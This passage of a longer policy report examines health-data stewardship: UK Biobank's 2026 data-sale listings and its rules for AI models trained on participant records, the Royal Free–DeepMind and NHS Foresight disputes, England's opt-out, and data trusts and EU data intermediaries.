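Until 2021 UK Biobank sent every approved researcher a copy of the data to analyse on their own computers. It stopped doing this mainly because of the size of the data. Borfitz (2024), in *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing*, reported that genome sequences for a whole population run to petabytes, or millions of gigabytes. With £20 million from the health charity Wellcome, UK Biobank set up its Research Analysis Platform, which opened to all approved researchers in September 2021. The platform is a secure data environment where researchers log in, run analyses on computers under UK Biobank's control, and take away only the results.

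At first, UK Biobank blocked downloads only of genome sequences. Researchers could still download diagnoses, measurements and questionnaire answers until mid-2024, when UK Biobank blocked those downloads too. Its *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows the Access Committee to make exceptions.

UK Biobank organises its controls around the "five safes", a framework that grew out of work at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. Organisations using it assess whether their data, projects, people, settings and outputs are each safe enough, so that one control can make up for a weakness in another, but UK Biobank's version had gaps in all five areas.

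| Element | UK Biobank's control | The gap by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff removed names and other identifiers | Each row still described one real person |
| Projects | The Access Committee admitted only health research in the public interest | Applicants vouched for their own purpose |
| People | Staff checked and trained registered researchers | Colleagues could borrow their logins |
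| Settings | A contract required security, and the platform later added technical limits | Older downloads remained on outside computers |
| Outputs | Staff reviewed publications | Nobody checked the files that researchers took away |

The last gap led directly to the sale listings. The block on downloads covered only the files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers still needed to download files they had made themselves, such as the graphs and statistics that journals expect, and nobody inspected those files first. Someone could open a table of participants, alter it slightly, save it under a new name and download it as if it were a research result. The rules forbade this, but the platform's operator looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened.

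UK Biobank knew it had no output check. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had one. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) criticised the missing checks and the lack of an independent assessment against the five safes. Checking by hand would have taken more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank was buying an automated system for 2027.

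### Copies on GitHub and a shopping site

Some researchers had previously uploaded participants' records they had downloaded to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, along with the analysis code that journals often require them to publish. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes such cases as rare and states that the charity identifies them within 24 hours. A March 2026 investigation found that the data had leaked through GitHub dozens of times, according to The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba*.

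On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered already public summary statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

One listing advertised records for all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank traced it to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, which reported that a postgraduate outside the project had used a colleague's login. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account involving a temporary employee. The remaining listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot matched data UK Biobank had supplied to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained for its own inquiry matched a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital.

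The tracing worked because UK Biobank gives each project its own set of participant codes, so a few leaked rows show which project's copy they came from.

The Next Web's headline about genomes overstates the leak. The oversight report describes tables of records, and nobody has ever been able to download the whole genome sequences. UK Biobank's belief that no data were sold is also open to some doubt, because its own contractor obtained one set of participants' records from a listing, and the oversight committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it, which it could not verify.

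Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved and, on 23 April, closed the platform to all researchers. Britain's data protection regulator opened a criminal inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence. The Health Research Authority began investigating whether there had been a serious breach of the ethics approval, but none of these measures retrieves copies already made.

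The larger exposure comes from data that UK Biobank had earlier let about 1,500 institutions download. About 700 of them have expired agreements and have not confirmed that they deleted the data. Around 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloaded data in April 2026, and all must end by April 2027. The committee's nine recommendations include auditing these deletions, checking everything that leaves the platform, and setting up a dedicated security team.

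This case weakens the claim that oversight makes up for a vague consent form. UK Biobank could identify the institutions responsible and shut them out within days, which is more than most contributors of private data could do. But it learned of the sale from a stranger, had not enforced its own deletion clause, and told its full board only a week after the email. The inquiry was also partly internal. The chair of the Access Committee sat on it, and UK Biobank's general counsel was its secretary, although it hired an outside risk expert.

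UK Biobank set conditions for reopening its research platform, UKB-RAP. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), the chief executive's notice to researchers, limits access to those who have completed their training and annual reports and deleted the data from finished projects. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that outside experts must vouch for the platform and that the bodies supplying health records must approve. Caixin's Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) says that by 22 October a security firm had finished its work and UK Biobank was waiting for official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to researchers, describes a staged reopening.

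### Leaving the study

A volunteer can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can choose between three levels of withdrawal. Under "No further contact", UK Biobank stops sending letters and emails but keeps using the person's data and collecting new health records. Under "No further access", it also stops collecting new records. "No further use" is full withdrawal. UK Biobank destroys the samples and stops supplying the data, and researchers have to drop the person from their work. In *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank tells researchers not to access, analyse or keep the data beyond what its policy permits.

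About 2,000 people have withdrawn fully since the study began. By 22 May 2026, 158 had confirmed that they were leaving because of the sale listings, or about one in 2,700 of those whom UK Biobank had contacted. The reports about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and earlier reports about researchers in China had led to 166. These numbers are low, as UK Biobank says, but they are weak evidence of approval. Another 109 people had asked to withdraw but their requests were not yet settled, UK Biobank could not reach about 9,000 volunteers, and the 57,000 who have died cannot object.

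UK Biobank has never been able to remove a withdrawn volunteer's data from analyses already done, and its founding documents warned volunteers of this. The limit is reasonable for a published average, because one person hardly affects the figure and the figure reveals nothing about them. A trained model is a harder case, because it may have memorised some of its training records and people keep using it for years.

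UK Biobank's rules on AI do not mention withdrawal. If a participant chose "no further use" last month, their data would be removed from the tables, but a model that a researcher trained on it last year would not change, and other researchers could keep using that model. American regulators have ordered some companies to destroy models built on wrongly obtained data, but a withdrawal does not mean that the data was wrongly obtained.

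UK Biobank is nevertheless in a better position to solve this than most data holders. It requires researchers to send it their trained weights, so it could keep a register of the models trained on each project's data and require their owners to retrain them every year or two without the data of participants who had withdrawn. Many medical prediction models are small and would cost little to retrain, unlike a frontier model.

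### Rules for AI models

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets the conditions under which researchers may train AI models on participants' records. Researchers own the architecture (the design before training) of models they develop and may license it freely. They also own the trained weights, but must give UK Biobank a copy that it can make available to other approved researchers.

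Before sharing a model trained on UK Biobank data with outsiders, a researcher must judge whether anyone could use it to retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent records (real or synthetic), or do research that would otherwise need the records. If so, UK Biobank treats releasing the model as releasing the data and forbids it.

UK Biobank's condition on synthetic records is stricter than a rule against leaks. Models trained on coded medical records have leaked little in tests, but a generative model trained on them is designed to produce similar records, so it would probably fail the condition even if it had memorised no one's records. A model that only estimates stroke risk from blood results would normally pass.

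The person who wants to release the model also judges whether it is safe to release, and the rules don't specify a test for extraction or a level of risk that would be too high. The experiments on memorisation show how much the answer depends on the method. UK Biobank's oversight committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a trained model into reproducing participants' records, and called for a faster review of the problem. An output check that looks for rows of participants in a table would not detect records memorised in a model's weights. UK LLC, a British research service that links health and other records from several long-term studies, avoids the question by not letting any AI model leave its secure environment, though it keeps that policy under review.

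Researchers also may not put participants' records into a publicly available generative model, for example by pasting rows into a chatbot. They may not post records anywhere a developer could collect them for training, including GitHub, which the rules mention by name. Some records may already have entered web training data through the GitHub leaks, though nobody has shown this. A record that appeared only once in the training data would be very hard to extract from a model.

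The platform currently restricts models more tightly than the written rules do. Returning researchers cannot download any results at first, so they cannot take model weights out. Limited manual checking comes next, and UK Biobank aims to have automated checks by early 2027. Researchers who still hold older downloads can train models on their own machines, where only the contract restricts them. UK Biobank is not yet accepting applications for new projects.

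### What a frontier developer could copy

The billing firm could borrow much of this. It could require each developer to apply and state which stage of training would use the archive, which products would run on the model, and who else would receive the weights. It could give each developer a differently marked copy. It could also reserve the right to audit deletion. Audits might work better for the firm than they have for UK Biobank, which had to police tens of thousands of researchers, because a firm that licensed its archive to three developers could inspect them all.

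The purpose test is useful only if the purpose is narrow. "Health-related research" excludes many uses, at least in principle, but "training a general-purpose model" excludes almost none, because the developer does not know what users will ask for. The firm supplying the data could approve only fine-tuning for medical billing, and a committee could then tell whether the developer had kept to the agreement.

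A secure environment would suit fine-tuning better than pre-training. To pre-train on trillions of tokens, the developer would have to bring its weights and a huge computing cluster to the data, and no single contributor's data could justify that. Even with fine-tuning, a rule like UK Biobank's would prevent the developer from releasing the model to the public, because a language model trained on the archive can write emails like the firm's. The firm's own clerks could keep using it inside the environment.

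UK Biobank also has a single steward, with one set of rules, one record of who holds the data, and one contact address for participants. The patient in the billing archive may appear in the files of a dozen clinics, insurers and contractors, each free to make its own deal, and withdrawing from one would not remove the patient's data from the others. A shared steward for many companies' archives could fix that, but the companies would have to give up some control over data they now sell separately.

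UK Biobank's volunteers also came forward to help medical research, and they knew that a charity would look after their data. The patient only wanted physiotherapy, and the clerk's colleague did not know that the email existed. British hospitals have likewise supplied patient records to AI projects without asking each patient. A committee for the billing archive could still reject bad applicants, but unlike UK Biobank, it could not defend its decisions by saying that the people in the data had agreed to let it decide.

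## British patient records: the Royal Free and Foresight

Unlike UK Biobank, which had half a million signed consent forms, the Royal Free hospital trust in London and NHS England opened patient records to software developers without comparable consent. The Royal Free relied on the rule that lets hospital staff share records to treat people, and NHS England relied on a permission for COVID-19 research. In both cases, the dispute was over how much the permission covered.

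### Streams and the claim of direct care

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to supply patient records to DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. The records were identifiable and covered about 1.6 million people and five years of hospital history. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill within days.

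Streams used a fixed NHS formula, not machine learning. The formula compared a patient's newest reading of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, with earlier ones, and raised an alert if the level had risen by half or more. Nobody accused DeepMind of training a model on the patient records. The contract barred it from analysing them with AI tools and from sharing them with Google, according to techyes' *Google deepmind royal free 2015 data deal ico ruling illegal*.

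The trust did not ask patients for consent. English confidentiality rules let staff assume consent when they pass information to people involved in a patient's own treatment, known as direct care, so a hospital laboratory can send a result to a ward without the patient's signature. The trust argued that Streams was direct care, and that it needed everyone's records because any patient might develop a kidney injury.

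Alerting a doctor about a patient on a ward can fairly be called direct care, but DeepMind first received the records to test the app, more than a year before doctors began relying on it. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an independent official who advises on the confidentiality of health records, told the trust that testing was not direct care, so it could not assume consent. Many of the 1.6 million people whose records were shared were also no longer patients, and the formula uses only creatinine readings from the past year.

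In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It reasoned that someone who had visited the emergency department once would not expect a company to receive their record to test an app, and it was not persuaded that testing required 1.6 million records. Patients could not object to a transfer they did not know about, and the contract did too little to limit what DeepMind processed. The ICO held the trust responsible as the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It made no finding against DeepMind, the trust's contractor, though techyes quotes the company as admitting that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data".

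The ICO did not fine the trust or stop it using Streams. The trust had to promise to establish a lawful basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect its duty of confidence, assess the effect on privacy and commission an outside audit, but these measures gave the patients no remedy for the original transfer. The law firm Linklaters did the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust was by then using Streams lawfully.

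Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information, seeking compensation for everyone whose records the trust had transferred. English law allows one person to sue for a group without each member signing up, but only if all members have the same interest in the claim. To avoid examining 1.6 million medical histories individually, Prismall had to rely on facts that were true of every member. Some had probably visited once about something minor, leaving a record with almost nothing private in it. The claim was therefore only as strong as the weakest case in the group, and patients with more sensitive histories could not rely on those details.

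The High Court dismissed the case in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Neither court decided whether the transfer was lawful. A patient could still sue alone, but the cost would far exceed any likely award.

### What Foresight predicts

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight inside NHS England's secure data environment, whereas the Royal Free had sent patient records to a company. They used de-identified data about approximately 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. That is about 175 events per person.

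The team turned each patient's history into a sequence of codes and trained the model to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a risk, they have the model continue a patient's history many times. If seven of 100 simulated futures included a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk would be 7%. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by a team member, describes a model that can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary, at any future date. According to NHS England, that vocabulary contains more than 40,000 types of event.

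The team built Foresight on Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for others to use (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*). The researchers could therefore run it inside the environment without sending Meta anything. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing, and NHS England states that neither could see the data or the model.

An earlier version, described in *Foresight* (2022), drew on doctors' free-text notes from King's College Hospital and a south London psychiatric trust. Software first converted the notes into medical concepts. The national version used only coded records, which the team called "broad but shallow", and they hoped to add clinicians' notes later. Adding notes would have made privacy harder to protect, since models trained on notes have leaked far more than models trained on codes.

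### A permission for COVID-19 research

Much of the value and most of the trouble came from family doctors' records. Each GP practice in England is the data controller for its own patients' records and is legally accountable for them (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). In 2020 the government directed the NHS to collect coded GP records nationally to help it respond to the pandemic, and practices had to supply them. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the family doctors' professional body, supported the collection as an emergency measure.

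In its privacy notice for the dataset, NHS England (2026) limits the collection to COVID-19 purposes, apart from a new exception for patients who give explicit consent. Those purposes are broad and include planning, understanding the effects on health services, and research "in relation to COVID-19". NHS England also promises that it will consult the BMA and the RCGP on every request for the data, that two advisory groups will consider requests for records of individuals, and that a public register will list who received data and why.

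Foresight did not go through that procedure. In 2020 NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, signed a single agreement with a consortium of universities to study COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, led the consortium, and a board at the charity approved individual studies. The campaign group medConfidential laid out this history in a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). The complaint counted more than 100 studies that HDR UK had approved without involving NHS England's independent advisers, and found no mention of Foresight in those advisers' minutes.

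Baroness Merron, a health minister, said in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025) that the agreement was older than the advisory group. That explains why the group did not review it in 2020, but it is a poor excuse for the lack of a review of a project that began in 2023. It also does not address the promise to consult the doctors' bodies.

### The objection and the pause

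The team announced Foresight in May 2025. Its restriction to COVID-19 research was public by 8 May, when Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported it. But the BMA and the RCGP said they had not known that anyone was training an AI model on the GP data. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

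NHS England also stopped letting HDR UK approve its own studies. NHS England's advisers then reviewed the new studies that HDR UK had approved but that were still pending, and declined to support most of them. medConfidential reports both facts, citing the advisers' published minutes. The advisers' decisions are the best evidence that self-approval mattered, because independent reviewers reached a different result on the same proposals.

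The ICO's decision is harder to establish because its investigation report does not appear to be public. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account by one of the complainants, reports that the ICO treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as the data controller and accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. medConfidential disputes both conclusions. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

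The project was still paused after August 2026, when the team published a preprint about it. Before the pause, the researchers had trained several versions of Foresight and tested them on COVID-19 outcomes, but they had not asked to take any results out of the environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that nobody has submitted the project to NHS England's advisers since the pause. No released results therefore yet support the announcement's claims about what Foresight could do for patients.

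### Was it COVID-19 research?

The defence of Foresight is stronger than the controversy suggests. King's College London argued that access at this scale was possible only through the secure environment, where the NHS kept control of both the records and the model. Scale matters because any one hospital may have too few patients with a rare disease for a model to learn from. Asking 57 million people for permission was impractical, and those who answered would have differed from those who didn't. The consortium had also involved members of the public in approving the work.

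There is also a reasonable case that the project kept to its COVID-19 purpose. Whether an infected person ends up in hospital depends on the rest of their medical history, so all of it is useful for modelling COVID-19 risk. The pandemic also harmed people who never caught the virus, for instance by delaying their treatment, and the researchers tested predictions of both direct and indirect outcomes.

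Foresight predicts COVID-19 outcomes and nearly everything else. The project's entry in HDR UK's register mentions simulating clinical trials and describes the work as part of a government mission to develop "UK Sovereign foundation models". NHS England's case study lists expanding beyond COVID-19 among the team's aims. A study confined to the pandemic could have trained a model to predict only COVID-19 outcomes. Training Foresight was probably at the limit of what the 2020 permission allowed, and the planned expansion was outside it. The doctors' bodies could have imposed conditions to keep the training separate from the expansion if anyone had asked them in 2023.

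Patients and GPs also had a grievance wherever that line falls. GPs are responsible for the records, were legally required to hand them over, and had accepted the collection on stated terms. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, warned in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that AI's benefits would suffer if patients could not trust the NHS to use their data only as they had permitted.

### Security and purpose

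Foresight's security was good. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, called privacy in such models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted them kept under strict NHS control. Foresight was kept under such control, and no outsider is known to have obtained any records.

The doctors would have made the same complaint even if the secure environment had been perfect. Such an environment can check logins, record queries and block downloads, but someone has to read the proposal to decide whether predicting hip fractures is COVID-19 research. Foresight skipped that step. The five safes allow a strong control to offset a weak one, which is sensible when the danger is a leak. Tight control of the computers does not solve the problem when nobody had authority to approve the use.

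Security did make the mistake easier to contain. Because the data and the model were in one place, NHS England could halt the work with one decision, whereas UK Biobank had to track down old downloads at hundreds of institutions. NHS England still has to decide whether to delete the trained model or ask its advisers to approve it for a list of COVID-19 uses, and had done neither more than a year after the pause. medConfidential complained that the team had not worked out how to show that the model contained no personal data.

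The government has since openly widened the purposes for which the same GP records can be used. NHS England acknowledges that the original direction covers only COVID-19, so ministers issued a new legal direction in 2026 to allow wider medical research. Pulse reported that it requires explicit consent from each participant in an approved study. Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) recorded that doctors' representatives had objected to reusing the dataset. The new direction would not be enough for a general-purpose Foresight, because it covers only people who have joined particular studies, and Foresight's main attraction was that it covered nearly everybody.

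The clinic in the billing example is in much the same position as a GP practice. It handed over records for one purpose and would be the last to learn that they were being used for another. If its contract requires only that the billing firm keep the data secure, the firm could train a model on the archive without exposing the data and claim to have complied. The contract has to state the permitted uses and whether they include training a model.

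### The national opt-out

The national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, lets patients in England stop the NHS using their confidential information for research and planning, as opposed to their own care. More than three million people have used it, according to the National Data Guardian's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025). Patients can separately use a Type 1 objection to tell their GP practice not to share their record for purposes beyond their care.

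The national opt-out did not keep anyone's records out of Foresight. It did not apply to the collection of the GP records, because the law required practices to supply them. According to its notice, NHS England considers the opt-out case by case when it later gives researchers access, but the opt-out does not generally apply to work on the pandemic. If Foresight was not really COVID-19 research, that exemption does not apply.

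The opt-out also did not apply because the data had been de-identified. It protects confidential patient information, meaning information that identifies someone, so it does not cover data that the NHS counts as anonymous. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code. According to medConfidential, NHS England's position is that research on such data involves no personal data. The ICO's guidance is that data treated this way, known as pseudonymised data, is still personal data.

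The ICO's view fits the records better. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children, whose record includes the dates of the births. Allowing at least 300 days between births, there are about 350 million possible sets of three dates in the period that Foresight covered. England had roughly three million births in that time, so at most a million women could have had three. Nearly all of them would have a set of dates that no other woman shared, and anyone who knew the birthdays of one woman's children could find the rest of her history. A rule forbids researchers in the environment from looking, and the risk is probably small while that rule holds, but the rule does not make the data anonymous.

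The classification also determines whether a patient's refusal has any effect. Removing a patient's name makes their objection irrelevant, even if they object to the NHS using their records to build AI models at all. Opting out now would not help either, because the model has already been trained. NHS England had agreed to respect Type 1 objections when collecting the GP data, but these would not have kept out patients' hospital records.

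Nicola Byrne, the current National Data Guardian, wrote in the annual report that because of the exemptions the opt-out "no longer reflects what many believe it offers". She defends some exemptions, because the NHS cannot plan services without complete information, and wants patients to be told the limits of any reformed opt-out. People also use the opt-out to register distrust. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, which health minister James Frith linked to Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's main data platform. The increase is only about 2% of the existing total, but each of those patients has also withdrawn from medical studies they might have been glad to support, and opting out does not remove what Foresight learned from their records.

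## Data trusts: what was proposed and what the pilots found

Nobody in the Foresight dispute had the job of acting for the patients. NHS England and the universities wanted the research done, and the doctors' organisations wanted to protect their members' legal position. A data trust would give that job to independent trustees, who have legal duties and decide how others may use a body of data. Governments, a foundation and a sister company of Google have paid for designs and pilots since 2018, but none is known to have led to a trust that supplies private text to AI developers.

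### What a trustee owes

In English law, and in legal systems derived from it, a trust exists when one person (the trustee) holds property or rights that they must manage for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Lawrence, sets out the best-known plan for applying this to data.

A trustee has a *fiduciary* duty, meaning a duty of undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries. Suppose two developers want the billing archive. One offers £500,000 and would train a public chatbot on it. The other offers £300,000 and would build a tool that stays inside the firm. The firm's directors owe their duty to the firm, so they could take the larger offer if the law and the firm's contracts allowed it. Trustees acting for the patients would have to choose the deal that better served the patients, and refuse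 both if neither did.

A contract with the developer does not create this duty. It requires the developer to keep its promises but otherwise leaves it free to pursue its own interests, and patients usually cannot enforce it because they never signed it. Ordinary negligence law requires only reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that courts can step in to enforce a trust, and that trustees must show they acted loyally and prudently when beneficiaries sue. Trustees may take a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust.

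This rules out both the developer and the billing firm as trustee. The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed that companies holding personal data accept limited fiduciary duties themselves. Delacroix and Lawrence compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes. They are right that a company cannot give its users undivided loyalty while also having to make money from their data for its shareholders.

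### Choosing between trusts

Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people pool their data rights in trusts. European law lets people see the data an organisation holds on them, move some of it elsewhere and sometimes have it erased. But few people use these rights, and one person's request changes little. Trustees could make requests and negotiate terms for thousands of members at once.

There would be many trusts. One might give data freely to medical researchers, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share almost nothing. People would join the one that suited them and switch if they changed their minds. A patient could choose a trust while well, instead of signing a consent form on the day of a diagnosis.

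Switching would affect only future requests. Like withdrawal from UK Biobank, it would not change models already trained.

Lawyers have also disputed whether data can be held on trust. A legal report commissioned by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded that it cannot, because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the trustees would hold rights over the data, much as a solicitor who holds a client's money on trust really holds a claim against a bank.

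That is a good answer on trust law, but they acknowledge a practical obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people appoint a non-profit body to complain or go to court for them. It does not provide for handing over the rights to see, move or erase data, so they think new legislation is needed. The right to move data also covers only information that a person provided, and only where the organisation relies on consent or a contract, so it would rarely apply to a doctor's notes.

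They also do not claim to solve the problem of text about several people. For genetic data, which also reveals facts about relatives, they suggest a family trust whose beneficiaries include people who contributed no data. An equivalent trust for email would have to include everyone the emails mention, and nobody has a list of those people.

### Cooperatives, unions and intermediaries

Other arrangements also put someone between the data subject and the developer.

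| Form | Who decides | Whom they must serve |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Independent trustees | The beneficiaries alone |
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote, and the board they elect | The cooperative and its members |
| Data union | Negotiators acting for members | The members, as the union's rules provide |
| EU data intermediary | The people or companies sharing the data | Both sides, as a neutral go-between |

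A cooperative gives its members more say than a trust does. In the Swiss health cooperative MIDATA, members decide which research projects may use their records. But people who appear in the data and have not joined have no vote. A data union bargains for its members as a trade union does, which works only if the members can withhold something the buyer needs. Delacroix and Lawrence note that a trust's founding terms could require its trustees to consult members so often that the trust would work much like a cooperative.

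### The Open Data Institute's pilots

The Open Data Institute (ODI) defines a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of ...", a looser definition than Delacroix and Lawrence's. According to the ODI, its pilots ran from December 2018 to the end of March 2019, and the British government paid for them.

One pilot, with the conservation network WILDLABS, concerned video and audio recorded in the wild, which might help detect illegal trade in animals. Another, with the charity WRAP, concerned food waste. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that worked on the programme, describes the third, in which the Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority considered sharing data on energy use, parking spaces and electric-car charging bays.

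Only the Greenwich pilot came close to dealing with people's private lives. Involve, a British charity for public participation, reports in *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?* that it asked Londoners about a trust that would hold readings from heat sensors in their homes. In a separate report on how trusts should make decisions, Involve (2019) warned that when many organisations supply data and people disagree about its use, a trust's legitimacy depends on how it decides.

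The pilots produced designs and advice, but no working trust was running when they ended. The ODI concluded that trusts could be useful and reported "huge demand" to explore them. That demand came from organisations, many of which wanted access to data, so it is weak evidence of whether the people the data described wanted trustees. The pilots never had to run a service, so they could not show what one would cost.

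### Sidewalk Toronto

A much larger test came from Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2017 it won the right to plan a district full of sensors on 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront. Its partner was Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation set up by the Canadian, Ontario and city governments. In *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing* (2020), Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor who sat on Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel, describes how the plan for the data developed.

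At first, Sidewalk promised only to protect privacy by removing identifying details as it collected the data. Local technology firms feared that Sidewalk would keep the data to itself, and other critics objected to surveillance by a sister company of Google. In its full plan, published in June 2019, Sidewalk proposed an Urban Data Trust to approve the collection and sharing of "urban data", a category Sidewalk had invented for data gathered in the district. An independent board would run the trust, and fees from the companies collecting the data would fund it. It would not be a trust in the legal sense.

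The proposal satisfied few of the critics. Fortune reported that it further alarmed privacy advocates because it could have opened the data to outside companies. Waterfront Toronto would continue only if Sidewalk dropped both the trust and the new category, and Sidewalk agreed by the end of October 2019, before the trust had held any data. The whole project ended in May 2020, which Sidewalk blamed on economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

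Scassa suggests that Sidewalk may have overburdened the trust by asking it to address too many concerns. Local firms wanted more data shared and many residents wanted less collected, and no trustee could have been wholly loyal to both. It also mattered that Sidewalk, the company with the most to gain, had drafted the rules. The board's independence was hard to believe in because Sidewalk had designed it and would later be one of its applicants.

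### The Data Trusts Initiative

The Data Trusts Initiative, which Lawrence helped to run with Delacroix, tried to build trusts of the kind they had proposed. The Patrick J McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported it with a donation, according to ML@CL, Lawrence's research group at Cambridge. In 2022 the initiative named pilots in the fishing town of Brixham in Devon and in a Scottish study of pregnancy and childhood (Gardner, 2022), along with a General Practice Data Trust.

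The Brixham project aimed to give residents a say over data about their community. The Scottish project grew out of Born in Scotland, a study that planned to follow a large number of pregnancies and the babies born from them. The University of Warwick's *Born In Scotland Data Trust* describes the project as an attempt to put the theory of data trusts into practice. A birth study is a good place to try a data trust because the babies cannot consent and will live with their parents' decision for decades. Trustees could be made accountable to the children as well as the parents.

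Of the three pilots, the general practice project dealt with records most like those at issue in Foresight. In the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023), researchers hoped that explaining exactly how others would use the data, and asking permission differently, would persuade more patients to take part, but nobody has shown that it did. All three pilots relied on grants, and none is known to have gone on to license data.

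### Europe's licensed intermediaries

The European Union has gone furthest in writing such bodies into law. Since September 2023, its Data Governance Act has regulated data intermediation services, which connect people or companies that hold data with others who want to use it. The European Commission explains that an intermediary may charge for this but may not sell the data or build its own products from it. It must be legally separate from any other business its owners run, and may not offer better prices to customers who buy its other services.

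An intermediary must also act in people's best interests when it helps them use their data rights, but it is mainly a neutral party and does not have to advise the patient to refuse. The rules do not cover most of the trade in company archives. A firm that licenses its own records is not an intermediary, and neither is a broker that buys records, processes them into something more valuable and licenses the result.

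In May 2026 the Commission's register listed 33 providers in eight countries, 22 of them in France and the Netherlands. The providers include health, property and space-data services, and few resemble a data trust for individuals.

The Act created a second register for *data altruism*, in which people or companies give data for purposes such as medical research and receive no more than their costs. Uptake was far worse than for the first register. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) reported that the Commission had abandoned its plan for a detailed rulebook because only one organisation had registered. That organisation, DATALOG in Barcelona, collects data about cities. Its services include a secure data environment, according to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026).

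In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would repeal the Act and move what remains of it into another law. The member state governments' draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would make registration voluntary and let an intermediary offer other services from the same company, provided it kept them separate internally from its intermediary work. According to the draft, the existing rules are too strict for providers to find a sustainable financial model. The governments agreed on their position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own position.

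*The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, by the digital rights network EDRi, defends compulsory registration and warns that the trust architecture "risks becoming nominal". The concern is reasonable, because if registration were voluntary, a company that dislikes the rules could simply not register. But the compulsory scheme attracted 33 companies in over two years, so it was not protecting many people either. For data subjects, the more useful part of the draft may be that it lets governments fund intermediaries.

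### Collective control of AI training data

Several newer projects manage data specifically for AI, though they deal mostly with material that was already public.

The Institutional Data Initiative, based at Harvard's law library and supported by Microsoft and OpenAI, helps libraries prepare their collections for training. In 2025 it released nearly a million books from Harvard's collection, about 242 billion tokens. It chose these books because their copyright had expired. Few of them contain secrets about living people, so the initiative has not had to work out whose consent it needs.

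The Mozilla Foundation launched Mozilla Data Collective in 2025 as an exchange where communities offer datasets on terms they choose. It grew out of Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences. A group could use the exchange to license non-public text, but its members would have to decide who may approve the license.

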